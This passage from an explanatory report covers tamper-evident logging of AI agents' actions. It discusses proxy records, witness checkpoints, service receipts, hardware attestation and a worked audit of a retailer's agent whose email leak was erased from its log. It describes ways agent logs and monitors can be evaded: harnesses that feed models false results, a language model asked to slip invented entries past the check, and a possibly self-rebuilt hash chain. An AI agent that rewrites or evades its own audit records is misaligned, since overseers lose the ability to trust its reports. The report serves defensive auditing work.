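Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so it appears in the log but not in the proxy's record. The researchers had already exempted this result for one harness. After seeing the alarms, they exempted it for two more and made one other change, which left one false alarm. A rate calculated after adjusting the rules to the data is weak evidence, so they froze all the rules before running the GPT-5.5 test.

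In that test the check reported 29 of 30 omissions, 19 of 19 inventions and 16 of 17 altered entries. The altered entry it missed was in the last tool result of a run. It also reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but these were real omissions, the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers compared 199 honest logs with the ledgers of other runs, and the check flagged all 199.

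The result is strong evidence for harnesses whose behavior the rules already cover. All three were in the earlier tests, and only the model was new. An unfamiliar harness is likely to produce many false alarms. The check flagged 27 of SWE-agent's 28 honest logs before the researchers widened the exemptions. The rules would probably also need adjusting for the retailer's harness, and an outsider should approve the exemptions, since each one could be used to hide something.

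Dai and colleagues later ran two more harnesses under the same fixed rules. The check flagged none of 56 honest logs and reported 52 of 56 alterations. The scoring script they committed to in advance gives 47, because it couldn't properly read one harness's database. They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to get invented entries past the check. The model found one gap, which they have since fixed.

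### A harness that also misleads the model

A record of model traffic contains only the messages exchanged between the harness and the model. If the harness sends the model false information and writes the same information in the log, the traffic record and the log will agree.

Dai and colleagues tested this case too, in 14 runs with an altered harness. Whenever a key test failed, the harness replaced the output with a passing result before either the model or the log received it. The proxy recorded the false result, which misled a language model that read the ledger. But programs also return a number when they finish, and a nonzero number usually means failure. The sandbox had recorded these numbers independently. Checking them exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and raised no alarm on 14 ordinary runs.

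The retailer's harness could do something similar. After the model asks for a refund, the harness could email the customer's file without any request from the model. The model provider's record would still match the log, and only someone who could see outgoing mail would know about the email. A record of the model's requests therefore can't replace a record of what happened.

### Who could keep the second record

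In the experiments, honest researchers ran the sandbox. If the retailer runs both the proxy and the sandbox, the ledger is another record that the retailer can rewrite. The second record protects against a dishonest operator only if someone else holds at least part of it.

The refund run involves several outsiders already:

| Action | Outsiders who could have a record |
|---|---|
| 1–4. Reads the ticket, account, file and rules | The model provider |
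| 5. Emails the file | The model provider, an outside mail service, the recipient's mail server |
| 6. Gets approval | The model provider, but only as the harness reported it |
| 7. Issues the refund | The model provider, the payment processor, the customer's bank |
| 8. Replies to the customer | The model provider, the mail service, the customer |

The **model provider** appears in every row, and *Hearsay* shows that its stored copies can serve as an outside record. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Each matched the proxy's record byte for byte, and the check produced the same findings from either set. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. Later copies can fill some of these gaps, because a harness usually resends the whole conversation with each request. The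 request after the email, for example, would also contain the email.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI deletes business customers' API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. The refund customer complains after some weeks, so the copy could be gone by the time anybody asks for it. Eligible customers can also choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A retailer that wanted to avoid leaving a copy could choose this option and give privacy as the reason.

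The provider also knows only about the calls it receives. The retailer could send some of its requests to another company, or to a model on its own machines. In the GPT-5.5 test, the harness could send traffic out only through the proxy, but nobody imposes that restriction on the retailer.

The **service acted upon** is a better witness to what happened. An outside mail company has a record of sending the email, whoever requested it, and a payment processor has a record that the refund went through. These ordinary business records may be enough if the auditor gets them directly from those companies and not through the retailer.

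*Notarized Agents* proposes encrypted receipts, which would be a standard way to catch actions that never reach the log. When an agent calls a service, it presents a token that authorises the call and contains the public key of the agent's owner. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, its result, the time and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key and publishes it on a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the signature.

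The design protects an owner who has hired somebody else to run an agent. In the refund run, the retailer both owns and runs the agent, so it would have the only key to the receipts, and the customer couldn't read them. An auditor who knew the hash of the token could still count the receipts, because each one includes that hash unencrypted. If the auditor found four receipts from the mail service but only three emails in the action log, the retailer would have to explain the fourth receipt.

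Receipts can be missing too. The public log could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. An auditor can avoid this by downloading the entire log or by having services publish to several logs. A service that colludes with the operator can also issue false receipts or none, and an action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt. As of mid-2026 no services issued receipts, and *Notarized Agents* acknowledges that they have little reason to start. A large customer or an insurer might give them a reason.

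### Attesting the recording software

The operator can also keep recording the actions but use hardware to verify the software that records them. This is called remote attestation, and the prototype witness on rented computers also used it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an ordinary action log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer.

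The method uses a security chip with its own signing key. As the machine starts, the chip collects a hash of each piece of software that loads. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the collected hashes. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of the approved software. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old signed response. Sokolov also includes a hash of the action's outcome in the signature, so the operator can't attach a response that passed the check to a different outcome.

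Sokolov tried this on a software simulation of such a chip. The verifier accepted a genuine answer, detected a change in the hash representing the AI model, and rejected both a replayed answer and a forged outcome. The test shows that the steps work together, but it offers no evidence about real hardware.

Attestation could make it harder to leave actions out of the log. Suppose the approved recorder writes an entry before it sends any email, and only the recorder has the password to the mail account. Then the agent can't send an unrecorded email, and if the retailer installs a recorder that skips some emails, its hash won't match the approved one. But the retailer owns the mail account and can create a second password for another program on another machine. The attestation would still pass, because it shows only that this recorder ran as approved, not that it recorded everything the retailer's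 systems did.

The verifier also has to know what the approved software does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that attesting secret code proves only that some particular code ran. So the retailer would have to publish its recorder's code or let an auditor inspect the code and vouch for its hash.

Attestation is also vulnerable to physical access. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how someone with access to a machine can defeat the protected areas of current processors, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such attacks as outside the scope of Intel's protection. Attestation is therefore more convincing when an operator, such as a retailer, rents its computers from a cloud company, because it usually lacks the physical access it would have to servers in its own building.

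Attestation can't yet cover the whole run, either. Cloud companies rent out machines that can attest their software, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attestation for the models that customers call through them, so the retailer could attest its recorder but not a model it calls through either service.

### When the operator runs its own model

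The model provider is useful as a second writer because it is a different company from the retailer. When an AI company runs an agent on its own model, the same company holds both records, so even a byte-for-byte match shows only that two of its databases agree. Keeping the databases separate may still help against a rogue employee who can rewrite the action log but cannot also change the other database. It does not help if the company itself decides to alter both.

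AI companies are also the operators whose logs matter most to the public. In the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI supplied both the agent and the model. In an incident like that, outside records come from the service the agent reached and any network or hosting company in between. A service that doesn't know it is dealing with an AI agent may delete its records too soon or be unable to connect them to the agent's owner.

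*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves an AI company's data centre. Devices on every cable to the outside would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to an outside verifier, while the company kept the original data. The verifier could later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which would be checked in a secure facility so that the verifier never reads it directly. Optical splitters would let the company confirm that only hashes reach the verifier.

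If the company misreports a fraction p of its records and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.1% and k at 3,200, this comes to 96%. If a single hidden email is one record among a million, 3,200 random checks have only about a 1 in 300 chance of including it. A dated complaint improves the odds, because the hashes have timestamps and the verifier can demand everything from the minutes in question.

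Cankaya and colleagues designed the scheme for international agreements on AI, and it would be far too elaborate for a refund dispute. They haven't built the device. Outsiders would also have to monitor the building, since the company could otherwise run another cable around the device. But the scheme is one of the few proposals that would still work when the operator, the model provider and the hardware owner are the same company.

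### Privacy and cost

A second record of the refund run, kept to prove a data leak, could easily contain a second copy of the customer's file, and that copy could leak too. The agent opened the file in action 3, and the harness sent its contents to the model, so a complete record of the model traffic includes the customer's address, orders and payment history.

As of August 2026, Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days if they used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, while OpenAI was testing a way to watch for misuse without keeping the data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers with the most sensitive data have the best reasons to choose zero retention, but if they do, they have no provider's copy to support them in a dispute.

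Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to settle the claim, with limits on who can read them and for how long. For an email, the sender, recipient, time and a hash of the attachment are enough to show that an entry is missing. A model provider could similarly keep a signed hash of each request and reply and delete the text. The retailer would have to produce text that matched each hash, so a missing entry would show up as a hash with no matching text. Nobody appears to offer this yet.

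The computing overhead is small. In *Hearsay*, the proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The second record needed 1.08 times the storage of the logs it was checking, although the prototype used 2.78 times because it saved repeated copies of files that two harnesses kept rewriting. A receipt in *Notarized Agents* is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create. Receipts for all 20,000 of the retailer's daily entries would take about 9 megabytes of storage and 9 seconds of processing a day.

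Paying people to review alarms will probably cost more. The fixed rules raised no false alarms on 140 honest logs, but with so few logs, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. The retailer's agent does about 2,500 runs a day, so that would mean about 50 false alarms a day. Someone outside the retailer has to review the alarms, or the retailer could dismiss a real alarm along with the false ones.

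Starting with the few actions that can do serious harm takes less work. Zhao suggests naming a second party to record each type of consequential action and routinely comparing the two sets of records. The retailer could name its outside mail company for emails and its payment processor for refunds, and let an auditor collect records directly from both companies each week. In most weeks the auditor would only need to match recipients, times and amounts.

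Witnesses are still useful in this arrangement. If they have cosigned the action log before the auditor collects the mail company's record, the retailer can't backdate an entry for the missing email once it learns that the auditor will find it, because the cosignatures will show when the entry was added. The mail company can have its own log cosigned too, so that nobody can persuade it to delete the email afterwards.

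## Checking an operator's claim that its logs are tamper-evident

Suppose the retailer's website says its agent's logs are tamper-evident, and in September the customer's lawyer hires an auditor to check. The claim is too vague to test, so Zhao would first have the retailer specify the policy it follows, the actions and dates covered, the records that would settle the matter and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The retailer and the auditor should agree on these terms before anyone reads the records. Otherwise, the retailer can pick a meaning of "tamper-evident" that its records happen to satisfy.

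For the refund run, the auditor could test this version of the claim: "The log named retailer.example/support-agent includes every email that the agent sent outside the company in June, and no entry has changed since a quorum of the agreed witnesses cosigned it." The auditor can use old checkpoints to test whether any entry has changed, but needs a second writer's record to test whether the log includes every email.

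### The order of work

1. Get the log's name and key, the list of witnesses, the quorum and the verification software from someone other than the operator.
2. Collect old checkpoints from every outsider who might have one.
3. Check the cosignatures, whether each checkpoint extends the earlier ones, and whether any are late or missing.
4. Fetch the entries and recompute the root.
5. Compare the entries with a record that somebody else kept.

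The auditor should finish the first two steps before telling the retailer which dates matter, because a retailer that knows which checkpoints have survived also knows which entries it can still change without being caught.

The keys come first because a forger could send its own keys along with an invented log, and every signature would pass. 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft format for AI agents' histories, deals with this by giving verification software four possible verdicts:

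| Verdict | What the verifier has found |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | Every proof passes, and a witness whose key the verifier already had confirms that the checkpoint extends an earlier one |
| Consistent but unwitnessed | Every proof passes with a log key from elsewhere, but no such witness has signed |
| Unanchored | Every proof passes, but all the keys came with the evidence |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key is wrong, or a witness refused this checkpoint or has a conflicting one |

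One witness is enough for the top verdict in this draft. An auditor worried about a split view should require the full quorum.

The verification software can also be wrong. Two outside reviewers of the project's own verification program each found, within a day, a case where it checked a signature against a key supplied with the evidence. The project then found an arithmetic flaw. The program checks a proof by repeatedly halving the log's size, but it used an operation that keeps only the last 32 bits of a number. If the log's stated size was 2³² + 1 entries, the program stopped too early and accepted forged proofs. The retailer's agent would need nearly 600 years to write that many entries, so the auditor should also check whether the stated size is plausible.

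### One evidence package

To keep the numbers small, suppose the refund run is the agent's whole log. The retailer's evidence arrives on 14 September: a seven-entry log without the outside email, a checkpoint of size 7 with eight cosignatures dated 12 September, and a list of ten witnesses with their keys. Every check passes, but the verdict so far is only "unanchored".

The auditor gets the agreed list of witnesses from the industry group that maintains it. The retailer's own key is correct, but none of the eight witness keys is on the list, so none of the checkpoint's cosignatures count. The retailer may have attached the wrong file, so this is only grounds for suspicion.

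Next, the auditor asks the customer and the ten agreed witnesses for old checkpoints. The customer still has the agent's reply from June, with a checkpoint covering the first seven entries of the original log. The witnesses have one of size 8, which all ten cosigned on the day of the refund. (A witness has to remember only its latest checkpoint, so if the log had kept growing, the auditor would have needed somebody who archived the older ones.)

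The customer's checkpoint and the September checkpoint both have size 7 and the retailer's signature, but their roots differ, so the retailer's key was used to sign two incompatible histories. The June checkpoints arrived on schedule, so the original entries could be changed for only a few minutes.

The auditor now asks for the eight entries behind the witnesses' checkpoint. The retailer replies that a storage fault destroyed entry 5, and sends the other seven with entry 5's leaf hash. Combining these gives the root that the witnesses cosigned. The seven entries are therefore the originals, and the log once held another entry between the refund rules and the supervisor's approval.

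Finally, the mail company sends its records directly to the auditor. They show that the agent's account sent two emails that day, one replying to the customer and one sending an attachment to an outside address. The surviving log entries include only the reply. Nobody else can use the account, and the email with the attachment was sent between the times of entries 4 and 6, so entry 5 almost certainly recorded the leak.

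The auditor can't tell who removed the entry. The retailer could blame a thief or a bad backup for the September log, but it would also have to explain where the eight unknown witnesses who cosigned that log came from.

If the harness had never logged the email, the verdict after four steps would have been "witnessed", and only the mail company's records would have exposed the leak.

### Proof and suspicion

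Most failed checks have at least one innocent explanation, and an auditor who calls every late checkpoint tampering will soon lose credibility.

| Finding | What it proves | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two signed checkpoints of the same size with different roots | The log's key signed two histories | A stolen key or a bad backup |
| A log smaller than an old checkpoint | Entries are missing from this copy | An outdated copy, if it matches the start of the longer log |
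| No valid consistency proof | Nothing by itself | A software fault |
| A late or missing checkpoint | The operator had longer to change the entries | An outage |
| A missing entry whose hash survives | The entry existed | Lost storage or lawful deletion |

An auditor who suspects tampering can often prove it. If a consistency proof fails, the auditor can ask for all the entries up to the older checkpoint and recompute its root. If the root differs, the entries aren't the ones the operator originally signed for. If a checkpoint is late, the auditor can compare its timing with the witnesses' uptime records and the retailer's internal alarms. A single delay is weak evidence, but the operator would need a good explanation for three delays that each followed an alarm.

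The 1F916 Protocol Project has verifiers treat any witness's refusal to sign as "diverged", but refusals in its format are unsigned, so a rival could invent one. The auditor should therefore ask the witness for the request it refused, which should have the operator's signature.

The project also recommends that a log return a signed receipt when it accepts an entry. If the entry never appears under a later checkpoint, the receipt is evidence that somebody left it out. In the refund run, the supervisor could keep a receipt for the approval, but nobody outside the retailer would have one for the email.

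### Entries that only survive as hashes

The hash of a lost entry can still identify a copy. If the retailer's backup company or a former employee produces an old file, the auditor can hash its fifth entry and see whether the hashes match. A version pieced together from the mail company's records won't work, because it would have to match the original byte for byte.

Companies sometimes lose logs unintentionally. Brian Kuan, who develops logging software, told Help Net Security's *Halo-record* about a July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. Kuan said the company reported that investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Hugging Face was the victim, so it presumably wanted all of them.

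Entries may also be missing because privacy law sometimes lets people ask a company to delete their data. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes replacing a deleted entry with a "tombstone" that records the entry's time, its position and the reason for its deletion. It also stores the original entry's hash, so that checking software can accept the break in the chain.

This is a sensible way to handle a real deletion request, but it creates a loophole. The rules for tombstones don't require a new signature, and the next entry already stores the original entry's hash. An intruder without the key could therefore blank out entry 5 and label it a privacy deletion. The retailer could do the same without rebuilding anything. An auditor should ask to see the request behind every tombstone. Here the data belonged to the customer, who knows whether they asked for its deletion.

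Storing an encrypted copy of the entries with an outside company prevents most of these disputes. If each entry has its own key, the operator can still honour a deletion request by having that entry's key destroyed.

### A log the vendor "runs but cannot edit"

Kuan's program, *halo-record*, records an AI agent's actions so that the company selling the agent can show them to its customers. Its documentation describes an audit trail that the vendor "runs but cannot edit", but later says that an operator can delete the records of a bad day and "re-seal the chain", or never write them at all.

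The format is a plain hash chain with no keys, so an intruder or possibly the agent itself could rebuild it too. If a customer saved an old hash, the vendor could deny having sent it, because the hash is unsigned. The documentation includes a test in which users delete a line from a sample log and see the deletion flagged in the report. The deletion is detected because the user doesn't recompute the later hashes.

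It also says that a chain held by the operator proves that nobody edited or reordered it. This is wrong, because re-sealing the chain hides an edit as easily as a deletion, as a commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out. Kuan, posting as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, agreed with the suggestion that the protection comes from publishing promptly, and added that customers would notice a missed checkpoint.

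The program can send checkpoints to an optional witness, each containing the number of records and the latest hash. If the vendor doesn't control the witness, an auditor can use a checkpoint to detect later changes to the records it covers. For example, the auditor can recompute the chain up to record 8 and compare the result with the hash that the witness stored for eight records.

This witness does less than the ones in a quorum. A plain chain has no short consistency proof, and the witness never receives the records, so it cannot tell whether a new hash extends the old one and might store the hash of a rewritten log. The auditor therefore needs the full log, as well as every hash the witness has stored, obtained directly from the witness.

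A witness can only reveal deletions of records it has already counted, although the documentation says that it provides completeness. The recorder also runs inside the agent's own software, so it isn't a second writer. Entries may also be vague because the program hides values that look like common kinds of personal data. For example, the entry for action 5 might show that the agent sent an email but not to which address.

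A more accurate slogan would be that the vendor can't secretly change records once an independent witness has stored a hash that covers them. For now, buyers may struggle to find such a witness. The program's example command stores the hashes in a local file, which doesn't protect against the vendor. Kuan plans to sell a hosted service, and agreed on Hacker News that no well-known organisation offers one.

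### What laws and standards require

A retailer could follow all of the EU AI Act's rules on logs and still give the auditor a rewritten log. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems.

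Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26(6) (on the European Commission's *Article 26* page) requires the same of deployers, the companies that use the systems. None of these three provisions mentions tamper-evidence or storing logs with an outside party.

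They also don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk.

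Two standards in preparation may add detail. In September, the AI system logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage, and the European prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval. Zhao couldn't read either text, so a buyer whose vendor cites either standard should ask to see the clause on tampering.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for identifying AI agents and controlling their access. A working group at the IETF, which writes internet standards, adopted the draft and replaced it in September with its own version, called AIMS. The June draft already required audit records to be tamper-evident. AIMS keeps that rule, but its section on audit records doesn't require anyone outside the operator to hold a checkpoint. Zhao also notes that the minimum fields leave out an action's details, such as an email's recipient,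 so an entry for action 5 could meet the minimum without revealing the leak. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes an add-on that would fix the exact content of a request before the agent sends it.

Sharif's proposal is an individual submission that no IETF group has adopted. It requires a hash chain but makes signatures and outside timestamps optional. It recommends storing each session's final hash in a separate system and having a component independent of the agent write the records, though the operator could run both. Its legal notes are unreliable, since they give August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's logging rules even though the EU had published the postponement a few weeks before.

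| Text | Status | Logging | Tamper-evidence | Outside holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required for high-risk systems | Not required | Not required |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | The same | Keep logs for at least six months | Not required | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Drafts in September 2026 | Their subject | Unknown | Unknown |
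| AIMS | IETF working-group draft | Required | Required | Not required |
| *Agent Audit Trail* | Individual draft | Required | Hash chain required | Separate storage recommended |

American state laws on frontier AI apply to the developers of the most powerful models, not to companies like the retailer. California requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these duties includes keeping tamper-evident action logs or giving an outsider a checkpoint. An auditor in Illinois could ask for both, but by 2028 it would be too late to create checkpoints for 2027.

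### Terms for a contract

Until the rules change, customers have to get this protection by contract. Kuan told Help Net Security that insurers are beginning to ask about tamper-evident logs and that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, now requires them. Kuan has a product to sell, but a company buying an agent is certainly in a position to ask. For the retailer's agent, the terms could read:

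1. **The log.** "The operator records the agent's actions in one log, with the name and public key given here. It will not start another without the auditor's written consent."
2. **The witnesses.** "A checkpoint counts only with cosignatures from eight of the ten witnesses on the industry group's list, version 1. Both parties must agree to any change."
3. **Timing.** "The operator submits a checkpoint after 100 entries or ten minutes, whichever comes first. The parties treat entries in a late checkpoint as unprotected until a quorum has signed it."
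4. **Risky actions.** "Before the agent sends customer data outside the company or pays a refund, the harness waits for a quorum or for a named supervisor's signed approval."
5. **Copies.** "Within 24 hours, the operator deposits an encrypted copy of each entry with an agreed outside company, which keeps it for three years. The auditor can obtain the keys to disputed entries without the operator's help."
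6. **Second records.** "The mail company and payment processor keep their records of the agent's actions for the same period and give them directly to the auditor."
7. **Deletions.** "The operator signs a notice for every deleted entry and shows the auditor the request or law that required the deletion."
8. **Missing entries.** "If the operator cannot produce an entry that matches a cosigned checkpoint within ten days, it must prove that the entry did not support the customer's complaint."

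The period is three years because the AI Act's minimum of six months could run out before a dispute reaches court. The eighth term will probably be the hardest to negotiate, since an honest operator could lose a case because of a broken disk. The outside copies in the fifth term make that much less likely, so an operator that accepts the fifth term should be more willing to accept the eighth.
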